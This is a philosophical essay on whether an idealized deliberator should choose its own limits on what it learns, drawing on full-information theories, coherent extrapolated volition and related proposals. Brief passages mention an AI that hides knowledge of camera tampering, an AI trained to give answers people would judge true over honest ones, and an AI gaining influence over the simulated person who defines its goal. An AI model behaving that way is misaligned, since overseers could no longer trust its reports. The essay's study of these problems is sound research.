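# Letting an idealized deliberator choose its own limits on what it learns

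## Why an idealized deliberator might need limits on what it learns

An idealized deliberator is a hypothetical version of a person with more information, time or ability than the real one. Some philosophers hold that what a person should value depends on the deliberator's verdict, meaning the values it reports when it finishes deliberating. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that an AI should aim at what idealized versions of humans would want. Most versions of the idea give the deliberator as much information as possible. However, some information might corrupt a person's values, and a deliberator that had learned everything could then reach a verdict that the real person has good reason to distrust. One possible remedy is to limit what the deliberator learns. In one proposal, the deliberator sets those limits itself, deciding step by step what to learn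 next and what to keep from its later selves.

### What a better-informed self would want

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Marrying him would do her no good. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from eating some, because he would love it. Cases like these have led many philosophers to full-information theories, which look to what a person would want if she were fully informed about her options, rather than what she actually wants. In the version Sobel defends, her informed desire for something makes it good for her, rather than merely being evidence that it is.

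Richard Brandt's version, published in a 1979 book, ties a person's utility to the satisfaction of the desires that his fully informed self would have. crazy88, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, illustrates a problem with this using the example of a person who wants to see a film. He would benefit from looking up when it starts, but his fully informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this adviser the "Ideal Advisor", so theories like Railton's are also known as ideal-advisor theories.

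In 2005, David Enoch asked why informed desires should count for more than actual ones, using the example of a watch. Charging its battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and there would be no point in improving the watch. Enoch concluded that people who think desires make things good have no good reason to improve the desires first. Sobel answers that the extra information lets the person judge an option by what it would really be like. In a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, the taster clears their palate between flavours and tries them in varied orders, and nobody needs to assume that there is a right answer apart from what the taster likes. This seems a good reply, but it leaves the theory with no independent answer against which to check a verdict, and that matters a great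 deal once information starts to change the person judging.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to the whole human species. He proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. His formula opens with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". He illustrates knowing more with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so Fred would ask for box B if he knew more. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a simpler way after another week's thought.

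The formula also refers to what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The remaining clauses have people grow up "farther together", since nobody forms values in isolation. They also direct the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to extrapolate those wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". As crazy88 points out, the proposal is more modest than an ideal-advisor theory. Railton's formula has to state correctly what a person's good is in every case, whereas Yudkowsky's has to help an AI find out well enough to act on the result.

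Yudkowsky was aware that other cases would be harder than the example of Fred and the diamond, where knowing more looks harmless. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Learning about box B hardly changes Fred. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what code he would want an AI to run. He would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible Freds would then write different code. He wonders whether today's Fred would even recognize these educated Freds. If two Freds learn the same things in a different order and end up with different values, the verdict is path-dependent. The better outcome is convergence, in which verdicts from different starting points agree, fully or in part.

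Information alone does not remove the danger of path dependence, because the deliberator still has to settle conflicts among her beliefs. Someone may believe that one must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that one may buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that the two situations do not differ morally. She has to give up one of these beliefs, and no further fact about suits or children will determine which. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's particular judgments, general principles and background beliefs support one another after mutual adjustment. A person may be able to reach several such states, and what she has recently read or felt could determine which one she reaches.

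### Information that changes the person who learns it

Learning about box B changes Fred's belief about the means to his aim, but not the aim itself. Two imaginary cases are harder. In the first, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and a man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Should his idealized self read it? The book looks to him like brainwashing now, but after reading it he would believe it had shown him a better way of living. In the second, people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine regularly come to see time in it as the highest good, because the experience sends such strong reward signals to the brain. These signals are of the same kind as those from travel, good food or love. A woman who now cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too.

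Filtering errors out of the deliberator's reading would block neither the novel nor the machine, because neither depends on a falsehood. A novel can shift a reader's sympathies through the lives it focuses on and how vividly it presents them, even if every factual sentence in it is true and every inference is sound. The machine gives the user an experience without needing to make any claims, and the user then knows exactly what that experience is like, which is what Sobel wants the informed person to know. An accurate forecast does not settle the matter either, because the altruist already knows what he would think after the last page and still has to decide whether that later opinion deserves any authority over him.

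A more promising test is whether the persuasion depends on the content of what is said. If a speaker could talk an audience into anything, his success is no reason to trust what he says. This test catches some kinds of manipulation, but it also casts doubt on attachments that most people are happy to have, since a child who grew up in a different town or family would have become attached to that one instead. And it misses the novel, which may succeed because of its content.

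Corrupting information is information that would change a person's values in a way that the person, before learning it, has reason to reject. The definition uses the person's earlier standpoint because people usually approve of such changes afterwards. "Has reason to reject" has to mean something stronger than "would dislike", or the deliberator could never improve. Yudkowsky wants the process to reach the point where people realize with horror that a normal practice of their own day was a crime, as later generations did with slavery, and plenty of people would have disliked the prospect of learning that. The definition does not settle whether the novel is corrupting, partly because a committed egoist will call it merely instructive and no neutral fact can prove him wrong.

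Giving the deliberator all the facts would make its verdict stable, since no later discovery could overturn it and whatever was left would be a matter of choice. That is a respectable argument for doing so, but it doesn't answer the altruist's complaint that the verdict might no longer be his. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on Yudkowsky's proposal, describes a similar worry about simply predicting what civilization will think in a thousand years. By then, everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains.

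One could also let the deliberator learn everything and then discount what it reports. Yudkowsky considered a rule under which an AI would demand strong evidence before following a positive instruction from a distant, incomprehensible future self, but would listen much more readily when that self said "stop". He had second thoughts before publishing, partly because such rules might make the programmers' first design too hard to revise. The rule would also give limited protection, because a deliberator that the novel had turned into an egoist could object to a gift to charity as easily as it could recommend a selfish purchase.

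Rosati and Sobel raised a different difficulty in the 1990s, about what a person would have to become to take in every option. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, attributes two arguments to her. The first is that the advice may not connect with anything the person cares about. An adviser needs empathy to grasp how blunt criticism hurts one's friends, and a person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by what the adviser then wants. The second is that no single standpoint is adequate for comparing very different lives. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness would be so changeable that she would have no character left on which to base a preference. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable.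 As crazy88 summarizes his argument, a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can impair her ability to judge another. She might live them in turn, with amnesia after each, and recover all the memories at the end, but a life remembered from a changed outlook may be quite unlike the life as she lived it, and the procedure might drive her mad. Sobel thinks that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

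Most replies to these objections weaken the requirements on the deliberator. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, tries to save the full-information theory by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. Norlin finds that Rosati has not shown the adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments don't apply to theories on which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, traces Sobel's result to the premise that the ideal judge must never err. Without that premise, the judge can make do with incomplete information. These are reasonable answers, but anyone who gives them accepts that the deliberator won't learn everything, and so needs to say who chooses what it misses.

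### Who writes the restriction

A restriction is a rule about which information the deliberator may learn, in what order and under what safeguards. The tasters follow a small one when they clear their palates between flavours. A restriction for the bliss machine might let one copy of the deliberator go in while several others stay outside, question the copy when it comes out and decide how far to believe it. A restriction for the novel might require the deliberator to read the best defence of altruism first, or might forbid the novel permanently. An outside designer, the person as they now are, or the deliberator could write such rules.

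A designer stands outside the process, so nothing the deliberator reads can sway the designer's judgment. But a designer who bans the egoist novel has decided in favour of altruism on someone else's behalf, and allowing the novel is also a decision made for that person. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers of such an AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He complains that people who want to build a few great moral principles into an AI never provide for the possibility that the principles are wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. A reading list chosen by the same Greeks would hardly be safer. The Arbital article says that even the instruction to "know more" seems value-laden.

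The person as they are now has a better claim to set the limits, since the values at risk are theirs, but they may not know enough to set them well. Fred the hunter-gatherer cannot draw up sensible rules for studying AI, because he does not know what there is to study. He might forbid whatever contradicts the beliefs of his islands and so remain comfortably mistaken forever. Or he might be curious and agree at once to look at something that no later version of him would have allowed. He may also have conflicting preferences about how to reflect. And if his present preferences about method are final, they are the only attitudes he has that nothing can correct. That is odd, because people do revise their methods. A person who learns that her favoured way of reasoning will make her lose something she cherishes may well decide that the reasoning is at fault.

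Letting the deliberator write the restrictions appeals to people who see both problems, because no designer has to decide whether altruism is worth protecting, and Fred does not have to make rules about subjects he has never heard of. The deliberator can also use what it learns along the way. It might begin with the history of propaganda and the psychology of addiction, and decide about the novel and the machine only once it understands how such things affect people. Yudkowsky hints at this when he remarks that the extrapolation may judge some cultural influences not worth following up and need not "search out the most appealing trash-talk TV show". The arrangement may also be easier to agree on. The Arbital article gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can both accept an AI that weighs the evidence. Similarly, an altruist and an egoist who would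 never agree on a list of forbidden books might agree to let each person's deliberator draw up its own.

To decide whether to learn something it has not seen, the deliberator needs a preview, which is limited knowledge about the information, such as a summary or a forecast of its effects. The altruist who has heard what the novel does to its readers has had a preview. The deliberator's later selves may also want to lift a restriction for reasons that its earlier self would have thought bad. The earlier self can guard against this by binding, which means removing an option for a later self or making that option harder to take. Since a deliberator can keep revising its rules, it makes sense to look for a self-ratifying restriction, one that the deliberator would choose again after reflecting under it. If F(r) is the restriction that a deliberator would choose after reflecting under restriction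 r, then r is self-ratifying when F(r) = r, which makes r a fixed point of F.

The deliberator cannot choose the first restriction on what it learns, because that restriction applies before it has made any choices. Having an earlier deliberator choose it only starts a regress, so a designer or the present person still has to set some of the limits. Yudkowsky accepted this for his own proposal. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he wrote, and he granted that the programmers choose the starting point, even though they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He left open whether different starting points would lead to different final definitions of what people want, each consistent by its own standards, or to essentially the same one.

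## How a step-by-step scheme works, and the proposals that come closest

In a scheme where the deliberator sets its own limits, its state at each step consists of its current values, what it has learned, and the restriction in force. It looks at a menu of items that the restriction allows it to learn, along with any previews. It picks an item or declines them all, and it may also change the restriction. What it learns may change its values. It then repeats the step from its new state, with a new menu, until the process ends. Its values at that point become the verdict.

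The state is (v, K, r), where v is the deliberator's values, K is the set of things it has learned and r is its restriction. A step takes the deliberator from (v, K, r) to (v′, K′, r′). If it learns an item x, then K′ is K with x added, and v′ = U(v, K, x), where U gives the new values of someone who has values v, already knows K and then learns x. If it declines everything, v and K stay the same. In either case, r′ = r unless the deliberator has amended the restriction.

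### An altruist with three things to read

Suppose that the deliberator's values consist of a single number, the weight it gives to altruism as against its own interests, and that this weight starts at 0.8. It can read three texts. A history of a famine adds 0.1 to the weight. A report on how persuasive fiction works has no effect by itself. A novel that turns readers into egoists cuts the weight to 0.2, but takes off only 0.1 if the deliberator has read the report first. These numbers are invented, and they define U completely:

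- U(v, K, history) = v + 0.1
- U(v, K, report) = v
- U(v, K, novel) = v − 0.1 if K contains the report, and 0.2 if it does not

The first restriction might require the deliberator to read a short preview of each text before choosing any of them. From the previews, it would learn how the novel affects most readers and what the report is about.

| Step | What the deliberator does | Altruism afterwards | Restriction afterwards |
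|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Reads the three previews | 0.8 | Previews before texts |
| 1 | Picks the report, and bars the novel until it has finished the report | 0.8 | Previews before texts; report before novel |
| 2 | Picks the novel | 0.7 | Unchanged |
| 3 | Picks the history | 0.8 | Unchanged |

A more cautious deliberator might see the same previews, permanently ban the novel and read the other two texts. Its weight would end at 0.9, and it would never consider the argument in the novel.

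The example also shows why the state needs all three parts. Two deliberators with a weight of 0.8 will react very differently to the novel if only one has read the report, so the values alone do not determine what happens next. A list of things learned is not enough either, because a deliberator that started with the novel could read the same three texts and end with a much lower weight. And two deliberators with the same values and the same reading will face different menus if only one has banned the novel.

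### What a designer still has to supply

If the deliberator is a faithful model of a real person, U is a fact about that person's psychology, which the designer can't choose. But the designer must decide how the menu works, where previews come from, how far the deliberator can amend the restriction, and when the process ends.

A deliberator can easily look through a menu of three texts, but not a menu of every possible text, experience and argument, so something has to search that menu and choose a few items to offer. Whoever designs the search has a good deal of influence over the verdict, even if the deliberator is free to decline everything the search finds. The designer also has to decide how long a refusal lasts. If the novel stays on the menu after the deliberator declines it, the deliberator gets another chance to read it at every later step, and reading it can't be undone. A deliberator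 with a 5% chance of giving in at each step has about a 92% chance of having read the novel after fifty steps.

Previews matter just as much, because the cautious sequence in the table depends on the deliberator knowing roughly what the novel does and that the report might help. Given only a plot summary and a title, the deliberator would have no reason to start with the report. Somebody has to write the previews, or build the system that writes them, and decide how much they disclose. The deliberator also learns something from each preview, so previews belong in K and can affect its values.

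It matters when the deliberator can amend the restriction. If it does so before learning an item, a self with a weight of 0.8 sets the rules for a later self that has read the novel. If it can also amend the restriction afterwards, the later self can undo those rules or add new ones. Someone who had read the novel unprepared might remove the famine history from the menu because they had no wish to become more altruistic again. A designer could allow only amendments that tighten the restriction, but then a mistaken ban would be permanent. The designer could instead impose a waiting period, or require the agreement of a copy of the deliberator that has not read the novel.

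In the example, the process ends because there is nothing left to read. A designer with a larger library needs another stopping rule, and the choice affects the verdict. In the table, stopping after two steps gives 0.7 and stopping after three gives 0.8. The designer could let the deliberator announce that it has finished, but a person who has just read a very persuasive book may be too willing to do so. Another option is to wait until the deliberator's values stop changing, but that would also happen if it banned every item on the menu, whether or not it had thought things through.

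### Handing the question to a hypothetical person

Four existing proposals have much of this structure. Two come from attempts to define a goal for an AI, and two from attempts to work out how much authority a person's idealized values should have. Because none was written solely to decide what a deliberator should be allowed to learn, they leave some parts of the procedure unspecified, and they differ in how much the deliberator is supposed to fill in.

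The AI proposals belong to an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this exact. He takes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain can spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is then whatever utility function (a rule that scores each outcome) the brain comes up with. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an online essay on the proposal, compares this to letting n be the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. Likewise, nobody could run the whole simulation, so the AI would have to estimate what the simulated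 person would decide.

Part of the motivation was urgency, since people who face a possible catastrophe may do better to concentrate on avoiding it and delegate the philosophy to someone with more time. Christiano thought the result was the first precise goal to meet his "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without any caveats and it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not regard it as an adequate solution.

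The designer in this proposal supplies a person and an environment, and leaves nearly everything else to the person. She has powerful computing resources and centuries to use them. She decides what to study, in what order, and under what restrictions, if any. If she wants a preview of the novel, she has to devise one herself, perhaps by trying the book on a simulated copy of herself. The process should continue until her views can be expected to have settled. Because she has so much freedom and may never have thought about corrupting information, the proposal's safety depends heavily on how careful she happens to be at the beginning.

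Early discussion of the 2012 proposal did produce one restriction, which concerned the AI itself. The AI's goal depends on what the simulated person decides, so the AI would benefit if she chose a goal that was easy to achieve. It might gain some influence over her if she started simulating it, or reasoning in detail about what it would do under various definitions. The suggested remedy was that the simulated process would start out taking no input from the AI and running no copy of it. Once the people inside understood enough to study the AI safely, they could lift the rule. A step-by-step scheme needs this kind of first restriction, which someone else imposes and the deliberator may later amend. But this one covers only one dangerous subject, and it leaves the simulated person free to read the novel on her first morning.

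Under the 2012 proposal, the person could pass the question on to someone better placed to answer it. A later version makes this the main mechanism. It appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center that deals mainly with how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. The report's running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Somebody could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that everything still looks fine, and the AI might know about it without telling anyone. If people could get honest answers to questions like "Is the diamond still there?", they could use those answers to define what the AI should aim at.

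The new definition is meant to fix two weaknesses of the earlier one. An AI that was able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract goal. And a simulated brain that has spent centuries in a strange environment is very unlike any real human, so it might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. The new definition therefore refers to people who live in the real world and have an AI to defend them. The present human delegates to a future human, who can delegate to another, and so on. Each person in this chain considers what they want their own future to look like, and the AI has to predict what they would say. Anyone in the chain may, but need not, delegate to a digital process that reasons about more exotic hypothetical people.

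Here the deliberator chooses a successor, whereas in the example it chose a text. An altruist who was worried about the novel might delegate to a future self who had read the report and the history, or to one who had read the novel and discussed it with sceptical friends. He restricts information through the conditions he places on the person he trusts next. That person then chooses a further successor and can set stricter or looser conditions. A practical advantage is that people have more experience of deciding whom to trust than of writing rules about what to learn. But each choice determines who makes all the later ones, so a careless early choice could matter a great deal.

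If the AI simply waited for the people at the end of the chain and then did what they said, it might by then be unable to help, because it had neglected to gather resources or protect people along the way. The definition deals with this by letting predictions about later people affect what the AI does now. If the AI foresees that it will fail them, it looks for a different future. But if a later person has grown wiser and reports that something in her past was a mistake, the AI has reason to bring about a different future in which she will not exist, so she may prefer to say that everything is fine. Christiano acknowledged this problem and doubted that the idea could work in its strong form, in which people evaluate nothing beyond their own future. He also thought that a person's regret about her own early deliberation would be a problem for any approach. The incentive to hide mistakes is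 especially awkward for corrupting information, because the people best able to recognize a bad step have something to lose by admitting it.

A long chain might also lead to someone in a very improbable world, and the AI has never needed to predict such a person accurately. The intended solution is to delegate only to people much like those who will actually exist. This keeps the predictions manageable but limits how much more the later deliberators can know than the present person does.

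The chain also needs honest answers, because the altruist has to rely on what the AI tells him about possible successors. Training may instead teach an AI to give answers that people would judge to be true, whatever the AI itself knows. Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback during training is perfect. The theorem does not rule out methods that usually work, or methods that use more than behaviour. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several of the second kind, such as penalizing an AI for the amount of computation it uses to produce an answer. Still, an AI that told the altruist what he would judge to be true would mislead him when he could not detect the error, which is when he most needs a preview.

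Even honest answers would not be enough on their own. The 2021 report mostly aims to get honest answers to straightforward questions, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. An AI that could answer these might truthfully tell the altruist that a certain successor has read a certain novel and gives less to charity than he does. But the altruist would still have to answer a different kind of question himself, which is whether the novel corrupted that successor.

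### Sending a copy ahead

Both AI proposals describe the person's situation in more detail than how the person should use it. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor (2022) distinguishes the reflection environment, which is the set of options a person has while reflecting, from the reflection strategy, which is how the person uses them. His favourite environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion on a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser who knows many schools of philosophy and tries to be neutral about values. The person can hold simulated conversations with historical figures or contemporary philosophers, and run experiments in virtual reality on copies of themselves. For instance, they could find out what they would value if they had started reading the blog LessWrong before the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer. Other copies might have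 sharper minds, feel new kinds of emotion, or live as someone born into a different family.

The person decides what to ask the adviser, which experiments to run and when to stop. At the end they give the adviser a precise statement of their values, in whatever format they choose. So this environment leaves the restriction almost entirely to the deliberator, including whether to have one. It suits both people who want to protect their existing convictions and people who would rather put off forming any.

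Its most useful feature for a step-by-step scheme is that copies can write up what they have learned, and these write-ups can serve as previews. The altruist could have one copy read the novel unprepared and another read it after the report, then compare their accounts before deciding whether to open the book. Gloor also allows the person to hand over authority to a copy if they trust the experiment and think the copy's insights are too difficult to put into words. This seems risky in the case of the novel. A copy that the novel had converted to egoism might well say that no summary could do the book justice, and if the altruist then handed over authority, a committed egoist would decide what happened next.

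Several of the dangers Gloor lists apply to the menu. Someone might ask for an experiment about different kinds of pleasure, spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget many of the ideals they arrived with. Someone else might ask the adviser for arguments that persuade lots of people, and get ones that exploit quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it become willing to give up all their other values for more. They might feel convinced of a morality centred on sweets, while anyone watching would suspect that something had gone wrong. He also doubts that any adviser could be completely neutral. He thinks these dangers are avoidable in theory but might be hard to avoid in practice.

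Gloor contrasts his favourite environment with one that imposes far more structure. A superintelligent adviser composes a tree of yes-or-no questions, and each set of answers corresponds to a type of values, as in a personality quiz. A designer could build the tree so that it reliably avoided fanatical or unintended results. Gloor would not want to go through it himself, because it would give him too little understanding of the outcome and too little control over it. The designer settles the menu, the previews and the ending, and the deliberator cannot change any of them. This makes the quiz about as far from a self-chosen restriction as a procedure can be while still asking for the person's opinion.

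One objection applies to self-chosen restrictions in general. Planning one's own reflection takes many judgement calls, such as whether to bring other people along and whether one could still trust an enhanced version of oneself. Someone competent to make these calls may also be competent to settle some moral questions straight away. Gloor points out that people are more used to thinking about the basic questions of morality than about how to plan a series of virtual-reality experiments. The altruist may have much better grounds for caring about famine victims than for preferring a particular order of reading about them. This is a good reason not to make reflection more elaborate than necessary. The objection is weaker against a modest rule, such as reading the report before the novel, that the deliberator can easily drop later.

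Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Gloor quotes with approval, describes an arrangement in which copies of one deliberator look after one another. He begins with a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, has unlimited patience, and can replay events with something changed. It is not much smarter than he is, it cannot modify itself, and it is alone. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, use any technology, meet any people it wants, including merely possible ones, and experiment with changes to its own mind. When one ghost tries something that might make its thinking go wrong, a crowd of copies supervises, supports and questions it. Once the ghosts have done this as much as they want, they report what they value.

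The arrangement has many deliberators, each with its own values and its own list of things learned. When the explorer reads the novel, its weight on altruism may fall to 0.2, but the supervisors haven't read it, so theirs stays at 0.8. This addresses the timing problem, because someone who hasn't read the novel can still decide how far to believe the explorer and whether anyone else should read it. Some danger remains, because the supervisors have to listen to the explorer's reasons in order to judge its new outlook. If the novel persuades people through its content, a good account of that content might start to persuade the supervisors too. They could insist on a very short report, but then they would know less about what they were rejecting.

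Carlsmith leaves the ghosts to work out the rules for themselves. He does not specify how many supervisors have to agree, or whether they may override an explorer who wants to continue, and he wonders whether the ghosts would find good ways to cooperate and to contain dangerous ideas. He also gives their verdict less authority than the AI in the 2012 proposal would give the simulated person's verdict. He treats the ghosts as possible advisers, whom an actual person may decide not to follow, and he trusts them less as they become more alien. The actual person's freedom to reject the ghosts' verdict is a final safeguard in case it has been corrupted. But that person has learned none of what the ghosts learned, and might reject even their best discovery for the same reason he would reject a terrible mistake.

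### Whether 0.8 is a better result than 0.9

All four proposals could produce either outcome in the invented example. One deliberator reads the report, the novel and the history and gives altruism a final weight of 0.8, while the other permanently bans the novel and gives it 0.9. If altruism had a correct weight independent of what anyone thinks, we could check which verdict was closer to it. But on a theory where the verdict itself determines what the person should value, there is no independent weight to compare the verdicts with.

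A more altruistic result is not necessarily a better one, though an altruist may be tempted to prefer 0.9 for that reason. A deliberator that chose its reading to increase the weight on its current values could read a second famine history with the same effect and reach a weight of 1 without considering a reason on the other side. Staying close to the starting point is no better as a test. The report-first deliberator ends where it began only because the novel and the history happen to cancel out, and a deliberator that read nothing would do the same.

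The 0.8 seems better partly because the deliberator has heard more. The deliberator that banned the novel hasn't considered the case for egoism as the novel presents it, and its confidence in 0.9 depends on not having done so. But the amount learned can't be the whole explanation, because a deliberator that reads the novel before the report has also heard everything, and most people would trust its verdict less.

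The novel lowers the starting weight by 0.6 without the report, but by only 0.1 with it. The report may help the deliberator see through the novel's tricks, in which case the remaining 0.1 is a reasonable response to whatever is true in the novel's picture of life. Or it may make the deliberator suspicious of any moving story, in which case the deliberator hasn't considered the novel fairly. The famine history still adds its full 0.1 after the report, which is slight evidence against blanket suspicion, but the report might make the deliberator distrust novels and not histories. A fairer test would be whether the report also weakens the effect of an equally powerful novel in favour of altruism. If it weakened only the egoist novel's effect, the deliberator should worry that the report was biased.

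If the report passes that test, the 0.8 seems easier to defend, since the deliberator has faced the strongest challenge to its values under conditions it chose for good reasons. The ban would be more reasonable if no such report existed, because the deliberator would then have to choose between never learning the novel's argument and risking a fall to 0.2. Even then, the ban would not need to be permanent. The deliberator imposes it at the first step, when it knows least about persuasive fiction, and a temporary ban would protect it just as well until it had learned more.

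## Choosing the first restriction

A deliberator that sets its own limits on what it learns still starts under a restriction, r₀, that no deliberator in the scheme chose. Let rₙ be the restriction in force after n steps. The deliberator chooses rₙ based on its values and what it has learned, both of which depend on what rₙ₋₁ allowed it to learn. An earlier version of the deliberator chose rₙ₋₁ in the same way under rₙ₋₂, and so on back to the choice of r₁ under r₀.

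Having another deliberator choose r₀ only moves the problem back a stage. The deliberator does not choose its initial values or knowledge either, but these come from the person whose values are in question. It is much less obvious where r₀ should come from.

The problem matters because different plausible choices of r₀ can lead to very different verdicts, as they do in the example of the altruist and the three texts.

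### Why "no restriction" is still a choice

Perhaps the designer could impose no restriction. The altruist, whose weight on altruism starts at 0.8, could then read the texts in any order, without previews. As before, the novel does most of its damage to a reader who has not yet read the report. If the altruist reads all three texts, there are six possible orders.

| Order of reading | Altruism after each text |
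|---|---|
| Report, novel, history | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Report, history, novel | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 |
| History, report, novel | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 |
| Novel, history, report | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Novel, report, history | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
| History, novel, report | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 |

The altruist can pick any of these, but without previews he has no good reason to prefer one. If he just works down the list, whoever arranged the list has decided the verdict. A designer who put the texts in alphabetical order without thinking about it would have chosen the last row.

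*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991), a paper on modeling people whose reasoning is limited, gives a similar example. Someone has 45,000 options, and the first on the list is worse than the second whatever happens. She will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better option is 20,000th on the list instead, she is much more likely to choose the first, although the options are the same.

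The designer can't avoid the question of order by describing a deliberator who already knows everything. The table contains deliberators who have read all three texts but have different weights (0.8, 0.3 and 0.2). "The altruist who knows everything on the menu" could be any of them, so the designer would have to say which.

### Four places to start

The first restriction, r₀, could come from the person's present rules for deciding what to learn, so the designer would not have to invent one. Carlsmith, who described the crowd of ghostly copies, gives several reasons to doubt that a person's actual attitudes can supply r₀. One is that they conflict. An altruist may believe both that he should hear every argument and that he should avoid books that have corrupted people like him. He needs a procedure to settle the conflict, but the conflict is about which procedure to use. Carlsmith compares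 this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system.

The altruist might already have an implicit plan for reflecting that the scheme only has to carry out, but identifying a single plan could take a good deal of interpretation. Carlsmith accepts that there is a fact about what a person would do in any fully described situation. But the rules Bob would set up might depend on the weather or on what he had for breakfast. His answer about which of these possible Bobs best represents his plan may depend on the weather too.

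Carlsmith also asks why attitudes about method should outrank a person's other attitudes. Someone may want a colleague to fail and also wish not to want this. Both are desires, and it is not obvious why the second should take priority just because it is about the first. Treating a person's present rules as final would also make them infallible. But a man might gladly agree to stare at a pattern of pixels that reprograms whoever looks at it, and his friends would want to say that this was a mistake even by his own standards.

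The charge of infallibility is more damaging to a theory that makes present rules final than to a step-by-step scheme, where those rules only have to last until the deliberator amends them. But the scheme does not help with the conflict between the altruist's attitudes, because it cannot start until someone has turned them into a single rule. It also does not help the man with the pixels if he looks at them before amending any rules.

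A designer's default would at least be definite, and it could draw on things the person does not know, such as how addiction works. But it could also carry the designer's values. A useful test for this comes from Yudkowsky, who imagines al-Qaeda programmers writing a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear they may be wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position, and plan to follow it themselves. "Study the Qur'an" would fail because he would never accept it. They need advice that could lead someone out of deep errors even if he doesn't recognize them at first.

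An altruistic designer could similarly ask what default he would want an egoistic designer to use. The egoist would reject a ban on egoist novels. The altruist might instead recommend a rule requiring the deliberator to read about persuasion before reading persuasive fiction, because that rule would also protect an egoist from a sentimental novel about charity. The test removes some of the designer's bias, but both designers may still share assumptions that the person would reject. For example, someone who thinks people discover what matters through sudden conversion might not want this protection.

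Carlsmith considers whether the default could come from methods of reasoning that work where people can check the answers, as in physics or mathematics. Scientists may prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple. But if there is no independent truth about values, why should a person prefer simple values? The suggestion works better for the factual part of r₀. Whether the novel converts most of its readers, and whether the report protects them, are empirical questions that a designer should answer by ordinary scientific standards.

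A third option is to give the deliberator time to think but no new facts. It could find the simpler way to fetch the banana in Yudkowsky's example, and perhaps reconcile its beliefs about the drowning child and the distant one. It could not stumble on the novel. But thinking can be just as surprising as reading. Lipman points out that someone may know the axioms of set theory and the rules of logic without knowing all the theorems that follow. Likewise, an altruist may know all the premises of an argument for egoism but never have put them together. He might do so after a few centuries alone, without having read anything about how such arguments persuade people.

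He would also keep his factual mistakes. Fred could think about diamonds forever without finding out which box holds his. Yudkowsky objects to asking what someone would decide "alone in a padded cell", because people normally form their values in contact with one another. These are strong objections to long isolation. A short pause before the first item still seems worthwhile, but someone would have to decide how long it lasts.

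The remaining candidate is a cautious default that the deliberator may later repeal. It might require previews and delay anything likely to change the deliberator's values sharply. The main argument for it is that the deliberator can still read a novel after putting it off, but can't undo having read it. Gloor, who proposed the mansion with an AI adviser, adds that people with firm convictions have more to lose from a poorly understood method of reflection, because it may lead them to give up something they now think worth fighting for. Carlsmith agrees that firm convictions are a reason for caution, but suspects that people who are very unsure of their values may also have reason to be cautious.

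A cautious default favours whatever values the deliberator starts with. If the deliberator grew up in a cult, a rule that delays every sharp change of values also delays their rejection of the cult's values. This delay is tolerable if it is short and the deliberator can end it, so the power to repeal the default is at least as important as the caution.

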